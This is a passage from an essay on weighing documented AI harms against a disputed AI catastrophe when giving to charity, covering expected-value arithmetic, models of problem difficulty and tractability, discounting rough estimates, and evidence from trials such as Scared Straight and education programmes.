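| | Chance that the harm is real | Chance that the remedy works if it is | Product | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 49.5 |
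| Disputed harm | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 50 |

The difference of half a life is too small to matter, but a donor who looked only at the first column of figures would have rated the documented harm almost ten times as high.

The example also shows that finding a better remedy can add more expected benefit than confirming the harm. Raising confidence in the documented harm from 99% to 100% would increase the expected benefit from 49.5 lives to 50. Finding a remedy with a 10% chance of working, instead of 5%, would increase it from 49.5 to 99. More documentation could still help if it revealed more victims, or if it suggested a better remedy by showing how the harm comes about.

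### The most that certainty about a harm can be worth

Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real, *r* the average share of the harm that a remedy would remove if the harm is real, and *S* the harm's size. The expected benefit of the remedy is *p* × *r* × *S*. Proof that the harm is real would, if nothing else changed, raise the expected benefit to *r* × *S*, an increase by a factor of 1/*p*. Certainty about the harm can therefore double the value of working on it if its probability was 50%, multiply it by ten if it was 10%, and multiply it by a hundred if it was 1%.

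The same limit applies when a donor compares two problems. If two harms are equally large and their remedies work equally well and cost the same, addressing a harm that is certainly real has 1/*p* times the expected value of addressing one that has probability *p* of being real. A critic who claims a bigger advantage for the documented harm has to show that it is larger, or that its remedy works better or costs less.

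A critic who thinks *p* is tiny has a strong argument. Suppose a documented harm kills 1,000 people and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion or so people alive. If the catastrophe has a probability of 1%, its expected toll is 80 million deaths, and removing one eighty-thousandth of the risk would be worth as much as completely curing the documented harm. If the probability is one in ten million, the level of risk that Price suggests accepting, the expected toll is 800 deaths, and with equally good remedies the documented harm takes priority. The catastrophe takes priority only when its probability is above about one in eight million, though that threshold is lower for people who also count the generations that would never be born.

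But this argument is about *p*, and better records of the 1,000 deaths would not affect it. The critic has to give reasons to think the catastrophe improbable, as Richards and colleagues do when they point out how much AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Someone who still puts the chance of catastrophe at several per cent has no reason to change their mind because of another wrongful arrest.

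The limit of 1/*p* assumes that the remedy has no side effects, but some remedies have large ones. Suppose a measure would halve a harm that would kill 1,000 people. If the harm has a 10% chance of being real, the measure saves 50 lives on average, compared with 500 if the harm is certain. If the measure also kills 40 people whether or not the harm is real, the net figures are 10 and 460, so certainty multiplies the measure's expected value by 46 instead of ten. If it kills 60, it would do more harm than good on average unless someone first showed that the harm was more likely.

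Doubt about a danger is therefore a better objection to a remedy with large downsides than to one with small downsides. An international halt to AI development would give up any good the new systems might have done, even if they would have been safe. Paying a few researchers to study how such systems fail has no comparable downside, so a sceptic could support it at a much lower value of *p*.

### When averages mislead

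So far the example has treated the danger and the remedy as unrelated, so that learning about one would not change the estimate of the other. They are often connected, and multiplying an average danger by an average chance of success can then give a badly wrong answer.

A puzzle in an essay by finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum name of Fin Moorhouse, makes the mistake obvious. A mastermind has two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it within an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1, and almost anyone could solve it. The mastermind flips a coin and puts one of them in a box. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about a half, so an hour's work seems to be worth about $250. In fact it's worth less than a dollar, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that hardly anyone can solve. (The essay prints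 the sums as $5000.5 and $2500, evidently a slip.)

The same thing can happen with a catastrophe. Suppose two descriptions of the world are equally likely. In the mild world, the risk is 2%, and a program of work would halve it. In the severe world, the risk is 40%, and the same work would cut it by only a hundredth, because whatever makes the danger so great also makes the work less effective.

| | Risk without the work | Share of the risk removed | Percentage points averted |
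|---|---|---|---|
| Mild world | 2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Severe world | 40% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Average of the last column | | | 0.7 |
| Product of the averages | 21% | 25.5% | 5.4 |

An assessor who multiplied the average risk by the average effect would overstate the benefit almost eightfold. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is negative and cancels most of the apparent benefit.

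In this example, stronger evidence of danger would lower the work's estimated value. A donor who learned that the world was the severe one would lower the estimate from 0.7 points to 0.4. The donor might then stop funding the program and look for one that would work in the severe world.

Dependence can also make a remedy look worse than it is. If the work halved the 40% risk and removed only a hundredth of the 2% risk, it would avert about 10 percentage points on average, nearly twice the product of the averages. A danger might follow this pattern if it were great mainly because nobody had taken an easy precaution. Which pattern applies to AI depends on why a catastrophe would happen. If it would happen because advanced systems are extremely difficult to control, the danger and the difficulty of reducing it rise together. If companies would cause it by skipping tests they could easily have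 run, a testing law would help most in the world where the danger is greater.

A single probability may also hide whether an outcome can still be changed. In an example from Forethought, a campaigner gives a bill an even chance of passing a city council. The members may be undecided, in which case lobbying could change the result. Or the mayor may already have decided for them, and the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying is probably worth much less in the second case, although the odds are the same.

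Forethought's model assumes that a unit of effort shifts an outcome's log odds by a fixed amount, so the resulting change in probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* now stands for the outcome's true chance. This quantity is greatest at even odds and shrinks towards zero as the outcome approaches certainty or impossibility. When people are unsure of the true chance, they have to average the quantity over the possible values of *p*, which gives *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*, where *m* is their average estimate. For an undecided council the result is 0.25. If the mayor has left the bill with a chance of either 5% or 95%, it is 0.0475, so the same lobbying achieves less than a fifth as much.

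Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may disagree about whether to work on it. One may think the outcome depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The other may think there's a 10% chance that disaster is unavoidable and a 90% chance that it was never going to happen, so no effort can make a difference either way.

Forethought applied the model to humanity's chance of achieving a mostly great future. Using its own best guesses, it found that this uncertainty reduced the value of extra effort by about 60%, a modest correction compared with the other unknowns. The formula also works only if effort shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the true chance is, and Forethought warns that this condition often doesn't hold.

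### Problems that pay off only when solved

Some work does good in small steps. Each cash transfer to a poor family helps, even if the next one never comes. A railway is little use until it is finished, but its builders can usually estimate the cost to within a factor of two or three. Mathematicians who worked on Fermat's last theorem had neither advantage, because most of a proof was worth far less than a whole one and nobody knew whether the rest would take months or centuries.

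In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt gives a simple model for problems like the theorem. He supposes that a problem has some difficulty, meaning a total amount of effort at which somebody solves it and below which nobody does. Let *x* be the smallest amount that might be enough and *y* the largest. If people have little idea where the difficulty lies between those limits, they can treat every doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that the problem is solved by the time total effort reaches *z* is then

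log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

To find what extra work would add, suppose the world would otherwise spend *z*0 and the extra work brings the total to *z*1. The gain is the chance of success at *z*1 minus the chance at *z*0. The two terms containing log *x* cancel, which gives the rule in finm's essay:

increase in the chance of a solution = log(*z*1/*z*0) / log(*y*/*x*).

Doubling the effort adds less to the chance of success when the difficulty is more uncertain. If the difficulty is uncertain over a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, doubling the effort adds about 10 percentage points. If it is uncertain over a factor of a million, which is about twenty doublings, doubling the effort adds 5 points.

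Current spending affects the result only through the ratio *z*1/*z*0. An increase from $1 million to $2 million adds as much to the chance of success as an increase from $100 million to $200 million, at a hundredth of the cost. This is the mathematical reason for favouring neglected problems, and it holds only if both increases fall between *x* and *y*.

A single best guess of the difficulty leaves all this out. For example, a problem might most likely need $100 million to solve, but could need anywhere from $3 million to $3 billion. The world plans to spend $80 million, and a group of donors could add $30 million. According to the rule, the donors' money would raise the chance of a solution by less than 5 percentage points. Someone who relied on the best guess would conclude that it would make the difference between failure and success.

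Best guesses can also lead people to give up too soon, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment on the essay. If the world planned to spend only $20 million and the donors could add $10 million, their money would seem useless because the $30 million total would fall far short of $100 million. Under the rule, their money has almost a 6-point effect, because the problem may be easier than the best guess suggests.

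The model leaves out some important possibilities. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. If there's an even chance that no amount of effort would succeed, the 10 points from a doubling become 5. A task may also include a large and predictable part, such as building factories for an undiscovered drug, and spending less than that part costs cannot complete the task. In other cases, extra work only brings forward a solution that somebody would have found anyway. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is common, and for a disease the benefit is fewer years of illness. For a catastrophe with a deadline, a solution that arrives too late is worth nothing, and one that arrives early may be worth little more than one that arrives just in time.

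Earlier failures also affect the estimate, sometimes by raising it. If the difficulty spans a factor of 1,000 and people have worked halfway through that range, on a logarithmic scale, without success, the next doubling has a 20% chance of succeeding instead of 10%. The chance rises because the model assumes that a solution exists somewhere below *y*. Someone who doubted that assumption would treat the failures partly as evidence that there's no solution.

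### How far tractability can vary

Catastrophes can be millions of times larger than everyday harms. Weak remedies could cancel out that difference if remedies vary as much in effectiveness as problems do in size. If remedies vary much less, the larger problem will usually be more valuable to work on. Thomas Kwa, in an essay that finm recommends, concludes that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability under certain assumptions.

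Kwa starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem one tenth as tractable would gain only 1% from a doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources, to reach the same 10%. He thinks humanity could do better than that on most solvable problems, including some famously hard ones in mathematics. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times as tractable as the first, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. The usual range is therefore 100-fold, from a 1% gain per doubling to 100%, much narrower than the 10,000-fold range in 80,000 Hours' scoring table for solvability.

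If Kwa is right, someone who says one problem is 300 times as large as another but 100 times less tractable is making a remarkable claim about tractability and ought to explain it. Advocates of work on catastrophe could use this point to support their case, since doubts about remedies would then offset only a small part of a very large difference in size.

The argument holds only if returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem. According to the EA Forum, the framework suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones, and the philosophers MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder have proposed a version that also covers constant and increasing returns. Hauling away a heap of rubbish has roughly constant returns, at least until the site becomes crowded with trucks. For a vaccine that has to reach billions of people,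 raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million may achieve almost nothing, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion may achieve a great deal.

There also has to be a solution and some plan for reaching it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because they had no way to attack those problems, even though success would have made them rich and famous. More physicists would not have helped much.

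Under Cotton-Barratt's model, this second condition seems to matter most. If difficulty follows a log-uniform distribution and doubling the effort adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of success, the plausible difficulties must span a hundred doublings, a factor of about 10^30. Few people could believe the range is that wide. Someone who expects so little from a doubling more likely thinks that there is probably no solution within reach, or that even twice the present effort would fall short of the minimum. For example, a 90% chance that nothing would work, combined with difficulty uncertain over a factor of 1,000, also gives a gain of about 1 percentage point per doubling.

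Kwa's argument is most doubtful when applied to distant outcomes. Health interventions may fall within a hundredfold range partly because evaluators consider only those that already have some evidence behind them. Attempts to influence human culture centuries from now get almost no feedback, so most may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of working as intended. Some may do harm, and if good and bad effects are about equally likely, the expected benefit could be close to zero however much people spend. Preventing an AI catastrophe falls somewhere between these examples. Researchers can test some safeguards on present systems, but part of the dispute is whether the results will apply to much more capable ones.

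Neglect of a problem may be evidence that it is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. Experts may instead have tried the obvious approaches and given up. In that case, an assessor who gave the problem full marks for neglectedness and an average mark for tractability would have overlooked evidence that its tractability is below average.

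### Comparing measures instead of problems

Because donors pay for particular measures, some effective altruists propose that donors compare those measures directly and use the three factors only for a first look at a field. The donor would estimate what a measure has achieved so far, reduce the estimate if the evidence is weak, and then ask whether new money would do as much good as the old. For a proposal with no past results, the donor would have to estimate the chance that the danger is real and the share of it that the measure would remove if it is.

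This can change the ranking. Suppose a typical grant against one problem saves 50 lives and the best available grant saves 60, while a typical grant against another saves 10 and the best saves 200. A donor who chose the problem first, judging by typical grants, would pick the wrong one. Comparing measures also reduces the influence of how people draw the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones, so that malaria looks more pressing than global health, of which it is a part. "AI harms" and "AI catastrophe" likewise cover many different projects, some of them probably useless. A donor can compare a rule against arresting anyone on a facial recognition match alone with a test for dangerous abilities before a model's release, without first deciding which camp has the more important problem.

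In 2013 GiveWell shifted its focus from charities to projects and then to whole causes, after finding that it could hardly judge a project without knowing the field around it. Its staff already knew the Cochrane Collaboration's work well, but to assess it they still had to survey who else was funding that kind of research. In unfamiliar areas, their opinions of individual grants changed a lot with each new piece of information. They also concluded that a field might be worth entering even if it had no projects ready for funding, because a funder sometimes has to commit to a cause before good proposals appear.

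80,000 Hours considers comparing interventions directly sensible where good data exist, but extremely difficult for political advocacy, original research and any field whose interventions have not been well studied. Much of the work on AI is of these kinds, whichever harms it addresses. Forethought nevertheless recommends focusing mainly on concrete interventions, because categories as broad as human survival may not hold up once people understand the situation better. In GiveWell's experience as of 2013, measures with strong formal evidence were rare, and most were in global health and nutrition.

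## When it is reasonable to prefer better-evidenced work

A donor who compares remedies directly will often have to choose between a tested one with a modest benefit and an untested one with a much larger estimated benefit. A plain comparison of expected values favours the larger estimate, however rough it is. Several good arguments still support choosing the tested remedy, but most of them concern evidence about the remedy, so they give little support to an untested one, even if the harm it addresses is beyond doubt.

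### Discounting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known of these arguments in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by a formula full of guesses, even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. A ranking by estimated value would favour the research.

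Ratings websites have a similar problem with new entries. BeerAdvocate solves it by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed a statistical equivalent. The donor starts with a prior, a view of how much good projects of this sort usually do, and treats a new estimate as a measurement that contains error. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

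adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5.5. An estimate of 100 with an error of 30 becomes about 1.1, so the project with the larger estimate is worth a fifth as much after the adjustment. More evidence weakens the discount. A second, independent estimate of 10 with an error of 1 would raise the 5.5 to 7.

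Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the claim *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of a million shrinks to about a millionth. Someone who instead allowed a 99.99% chance that the claim was nonsense would still value it at 100. Karnofsky concluded that donors who discount their estimates by an amount that feels cautious may still be discounting far too little.

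The philosopher Toby Ord, replying for the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should pull estimates towards a prior. But he argued that the mugger's case doesn't fit a bell curve, and that adjusting towards a prior is a way of calculating expected value properly, not a reason to stop maximising it. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they span only a tenfold range, it spends about $260.

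The discount is still sound in principle, especially for someone picking the best of many options. The highest of many rough estimates is usually too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution, although Karnofsky didn't use the term "optimizer's curse".

The relevant error is in the estimate of a project's whole effect, which includes uncertainty about both the harm and the remedy. The table below uses invented figures to show how the two combine. A typical project scores 1, most score between 0.1 and 10, and each project in the table has an estimated score of 10. The calculation applies Karnofsky's formula to the logarithms of the scores, because the size of a harm and the effect of a remedy multiply. The variances of the two errors then add, provided the errors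 are independent.

| | Typical error about the harm | Typical error about the remedy | Adjusted estimate (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm, untested remedy | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.1 |
| The same harm, measured exactly | None | 3.2-fold | 3.2 |
| Documented harm, tested remedy | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 8.4 |
| Disputed harm, untested remedy | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.5 |
| Disputed harm, tested remedy | 10-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6 |

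Perfect records of the documented harm would barely change its score, but a test that confirmed the estimate for the remedy would almost triple it. For the disputed harm, a test of the remedy would change the score little because most of the doubt is about the danger. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives documented harms some advantage, about twofold here, when the remedies are equally uncertain.

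A larger estimate could outweigh it. If someone estimated that work on the disputed harm was a million times as good as a typical project, and the errors were still tenfold and 3.2-fold, the adjusted score would be 10. In the mugging example, a bigger claim counts for less because the error grows in step with the claim. Whether AI catastrophe resembles the mugging depends on the strength of the reasons for expecting one, which the formula does not measure.

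Karnofsky also worried that if donors reward the highest estimates regardless of the evidence behind them, charities have a reason to make large claims and publish few details that anyone could check. Donors who prefer firm evidence reward organisations that measure their own results. A group that documents a harm thoroughly but never examines whether its campaigns reduce that harm would not benefit.

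### Unproven causes and unproven remedies

In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, Peter Wildeford (2013, writing as Peter Hurford) argued that donors to speculative work have to rely on common sense, which has a poor record. One published estimate said deworming could save a year of healthy life for $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43. GiveWell had also estimated that the health charity VillageReach saved lives for under $1,000 each, but later became unsure that it had any effect. Wildeford expected estimates for reducing the risk of human extinction to be worse, because nobody gets feedback on them, and he preferred to give to GiveWell's top charities.

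Wildeford's title is about causes, but his deworming evidence is about remedies. The error was in the estimate of how much good a particular treatment did for the money, not in the belief that children had worms. A donor could make the same mistake with an untested audit for biased hiring software. Some of his other arguments do concern the problem. He says experts predict badly when they study changing human behaviour without feedback, and he warns that people overestimate the probability of long chains of events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only 35%.

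He also compares speculative causes to a lottery that charges $2 for a chance to win $100 and doesn't disclose the odds. He would find the bet unappealing even if he knew the odds were between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. Yet if the odds are spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the $2 ticket is worth about $3.45 on average. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* gave a better reason to refuse, which is that whoever runs a lottery sets the rules so that players lose. Nobody sets the odds of a natural danger that way, though people who ask for donations choose which figures to present.

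Other commenters said that "speculative" needed a definition. The word might cover political advocacy, climate work, or GiveWell itself in its early days, and a rule against all of these would exclude much of what campaigners on present AI harms do. Some pointed out that Wildeford says the far future matters most, yet nobody has shown how malaria nets affect it. One asked whether the failed social programs he cited were a random sample or were chosen because they were surprising.

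The most practical reply concerned one of Wildeford's examples, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make advanced AI safe. A commenter suggested that the best way to learn whether MIRI was useless might be to give it $150 million for foundational research and wait 15 to 20 years. This test would be expensive, and its results might arrive too late. But if funders reject work because it is unproven, it may never get the money it needs to produce evidence.

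### Bets that usually fail

Karnofsky himself later defended paying for work without strong evidence. In 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that he would consider a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He called the riskier approach "hits-based giving", because a few great successes have to make up for many failures. He argued that a funder who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded.

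This is compatible with his earlier argument if somebody has already discounted the 10% and the 5,000, but that may not be the case. Coefficient Giving's more recent statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, concedes that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour less risky work. It also lists disappointments, including the funder's grants for gene drives, a genetic technology intended to combat malaria. These grants have advanced the science but haven't yet saved lives.

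A large funder can tolerate failure more easily than a small donor. If it makes 100 independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000. But if the true chance of success is 1%, all of them will fail more than a third of the time, and the grants will save a tenth as many lives on average. The essay *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study to find out how often such grants succeed.

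Karnofsky's main evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving adds the March of Dimes, which funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Karnofsky acknowledges that failed bets are less likely to be remembered. In all these cases, the problem was clear and only the remedy was in doubt. They are therefore good precedents for backing an unproven remedy for a documented AI harm, but weaker ones for work on a danger whose existence is disputed, because nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that didn't happen the way they could count polio cases.

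### The wish to make a difference

Some donors prefer reliable work because they want to be sure their own money does some good. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference a donor makes as how much better the world is if the donor acts than if they do nothing. A donor who is averse to risk in that difference would rather save ten people for certain than have an even chance of saving twenty or none.

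The preference can explain why a donor might split $1,000 between two health charities. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing no good, splitting the money cuts the chance of doing no good at all from 50% to 25%. The preference can also explain why someone who thinks preventing extinction is enormously valuable still gives to global health, because a $1,000 donation might have only one chance in a trillion trillion of deciding whether humanity survives.

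Greaves and her co-authors argue that this preference isn't pure benevolence. Their example involves a coin toss that affects how good the world will be, here with a bonus of one unit for option B:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A always adds 10, while option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so a donor who dislikes risk enough will choose A. But without the donation, the world's value would be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Its total value is therefore equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 21 under B. Someone who cared only about how good the world is would choose B. Greaves and colleagues say that B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some level.

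Donors with this preference can also do worse as a group. Suppose two people can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a harmless gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Four lives are saved whether both people choose the certain option or both gamble, but the certain option causes two small harms in total. If each person avoids the gamble to protect their own record, other people suffer harms that could have been avoided.

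A similar problem arises for donors who dislike unknown odds more than known ones. They may favour a health program with trial data over work to prevent extinction, where the chance of success is largely guesswork. But humanity's prospects are already highly uncertain, and work to reduce the danger need not make them more so, even though the donor's own contribution is harder to predict.

These objections don't show that it is wrong to want to make a difference. Greaves and her co-authors accept that other moral considerations may count, and suggest that donors who prefer to make a difference themselves may partly want their own lives to have more meaning. A donor may also find it much easier to judge what a gift will add than how the whole world will fare, and could follow that preference as a rule of thumb.

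The preference depends on the chance that a donor's action changes the outcome, and hardly at all on how certain the problem is. Even if extinction were certain without a successful intervention, a $1,000 donation would be very unlikely to prevent it. Many efforts against documented harms are also very unlikely to succeed or fail because of one such donation. For example, a small donation to a campaign for a bill restricting police use of face recognition will almost certainly not decide whether the bill passes. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference would do better to pay one wrongly arrested person's legal fees.

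Much also depends on what counts as making a difference. In two of the three models in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, work on existential risk counts only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A donor who also valued lowering the probability of catastrophe would find such work less of a gamble, provided it reliably lowered that probability.

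### Claims of people already harmed

Other reasons for priority concern the harm itself. In 1987 a child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and people sent her family $700,000. Norman Daniels uses her case in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) to illustrate that people often give more to rescue one identified person than to save a larger number of statistical victims, whom nobody can identify in advance. *Two Dreams* (2012), from the same issue of the *Hastings Center Report*, describes the resulting dispute over whether to spend scarce health-care money on patients in the news when it might help more people who are unknown.

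One defence of the preference rests on what each person stands to lose. A rescue might save a trapped miner from certain death, while a safety measure at the same price would spare each of 1,000 people a 1-in-500 risk of dying. The safety measure would save two lives on average, but the miner has more at stake than any one of the 1,000. The usual objection is that two of them will probably die without the measure, and each will lose as much as the miner, although nobody yet knows their names. On a more modest view, being identified should only break ties, so it would still be better to save two unknown people than one known person.

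Either way, the argument applies to less of the AI dispute than it first seems to. The man police arrested last year after a false face match is an identified victim. The people a new rule would protect next year are statistical victims, as are those who would die in a future catastrophe. The fact that the man is identified can be a reason to help him clear his name, but it is no reason to put preventing the next arrest ahead of preventing the catastrophe.

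Duties of redress, by contrast, come from having caused harm. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window owes the neighbour a new one, even if the money would do more good as a donation to a malaria charity. A police force that jails an innocent person, or a company whose software wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, also owes that person something, and it cannot meet that obligation by paying for research on AI catastrophe. This can justify giving documented harms priority whether or not they are more tractable.

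The duty falls mainly on whoever caused the harm. A foundation that had no part in the arrest may choose to help, but it does not have this duty. Governments are in a different position because their own agencies cause some of these injuries and they run the courts where victims can claim against companies. A legislator could reasonably put such claims ahead of projects with a higher expected value, but a private donor would need another reason to do so.

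Neither consideration determines which measure to choose. Redress might be money, a corrected record, a public apology or the withdrawal of the software, and victims may disagree about what would make things right. A duty to help people is a poor reason to give them help that fails, so if a company promises that the injury won't happen again, somebody still has to find out whether its new safeguard works.

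### Paying to find out

Doubt about a remedy can be a reason to fund it, because trying it may show whether it works. Economists call the benefit of learning something before a decision the value of information. Wildeford's scepticism did not extend to projects that would teach donors something useful, though he thought few organisations measured their work well enough to qualify.

Suppose a fund could spend its whole budget on an established remedy that would save 300 lives. An untested alternative has a 20% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The alternative would save only 200 lives on average, so the fund should prefer the established remedy if it has to choose now. But suppose a trial costing a tenth of the budget would show for certain whether the alternative works. If it does, the fund can spend the remaining money on it and save 900 lives. If it doesn't, the fund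 can return to the established remedy and save 270. With the trial, the fund would save 396 lives on average, 96 more than without it.

In this example the trial would be worth almost a third of the budget. If the alternative had only a 2% chance of working, the same trial would reduce the average to about 283 lives and wouldn't be worthwhile, unless other funders could use the result. A trial is also wasted on a funder who would pay for the same measure whatever the result.

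Trials of this kind suit work on documented AI harms because that work gets quicker feedback. Before anyone campaigns for a national rule that officers must corroborate every face match, a few police forces could try the rule.

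## Controlled trials of remedies for well-established problems

Funders of trials should be ready for disappointing results. Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of remedies for crime, poor schooling and unemployment. Nobody seriously doubted that these problems existed, and most of the remedies had a sensible theory behind them, so the results give a rough idea of how often a plausible remedy for a well-established problem works.

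### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison started a program to frighten teenagers out of crime. Teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited the prison, and the inmates confronted them with descriptions of life inside, often including exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The theory was that seeing where crime led would deter them.

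A 1979 television documentary made the Scared Straight program famous by reporting that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their prison visit. According to Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, more than 30 jurisdictions copied the program and a US House committee held hearings on it. The visits looked tough on crime, cost very little (less than a dollar per participant in Maryland), and gave prisoners a chance to do some good.

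The film had no comparison group. In a trial published in 1982, the criminologist James Finckenauer randomly assigned 82 young people either to visit the New Jersey prison or to stay away. Over the next six months, 41% of the visitors committed new offences, compared with 11% of the others. So 89% of those who didn't visit stayed out of trouble, over a period twice as long as the film had followed its 17 teenagers. The prison visits may therefore have contributed little to the film's 94% success rate, although the comparison is rough because some of Finckenauer's participants weren't delinquents. His trial also had a serious flaw, since three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers to him did not assign them correctly.

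Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials, with 946 participants in all, that compared prison visits with doing nothing. Seven had usable figures for the share of each group that reoffended, and the table shows six of these. The trials used different measures of reoffending, such as arrests, police contacts or court petitions, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Young people assigned | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one |
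|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (visit without counselling) | 160, in four groups | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% |

In the seventh trial, also in Michigan, the two groups barely differed. Across all seven, the odds of reoffending were about 1.7 times as high among the visitors, with a confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. If 30 of every 100 teenagers would have reoffended without the visit, about 42 would reoffend after it. Leaving out Finckenauer's flawed trial lowers the ratio to 1.47, which is still statistically significant. The two trials outside these seven reported no effect.

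The state's corrections department reported the first Michigan result in a brief internal document twelve years before the film, and paid it little attention. Later evaluators also collected evidence that made the visits look good. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the program. In California, the visitors' attitudes improved on all eight scales, but more of them were arrested than in the control group.

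None of the evaluators reported trouble delivering the visits, so the theory behind them seems to be at fault. Nobody knows exactly where it goes wrong, because the trials did not collect the data that would explain the result. The 1967 program, a tour with no presentation, had one of the worst results, which counts against Petrosino and colleagues' earlier suspicion that brutal presentations provoked the teenagers.

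The trials did not end the visits. After the bad result in California, officials stopped the evaluation and kept the program. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for students at risk of committing crimes. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, later made a series called *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the highest-rated program in its channel's history. Shapiro objected that all the trials dated from 1992 or earlier and that the visits had changed since. He may be right that they changed, but that is a reason to test the new visits in a trial rather than assume they work.

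### Success rates in schools and criminal justice

Prison visits are an extreme case, since most programs that fail just achieve little. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American nonprofit, tallied the results of education trials in *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013). The institute, part of the US Department of Education, had paid for trials of 90 curricula, teacher-training schemes, software packages and other measures. Only 11, or 12%, did better than what schools were already doing. Among the 77 whose trials had no major flaws, seven did.

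The Coalition judged programs strictly, counting them as failures if they improved teachers' knowledge but not their pupils' results. It also counted two programs as failures because their benefits, though statistically significant, were small, at 0.05 and 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread).

A benefit of 0.06 is about average. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) analysed 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils, all commissioned by either a British or an American body, both of which publish every result. The mean effect was 0.06 standard deviations. By comparison, American pupils gain about 0.23 on a standardised reading test between fifth and sixth grade. Only 23% of the trials found a statistically significant benefit.

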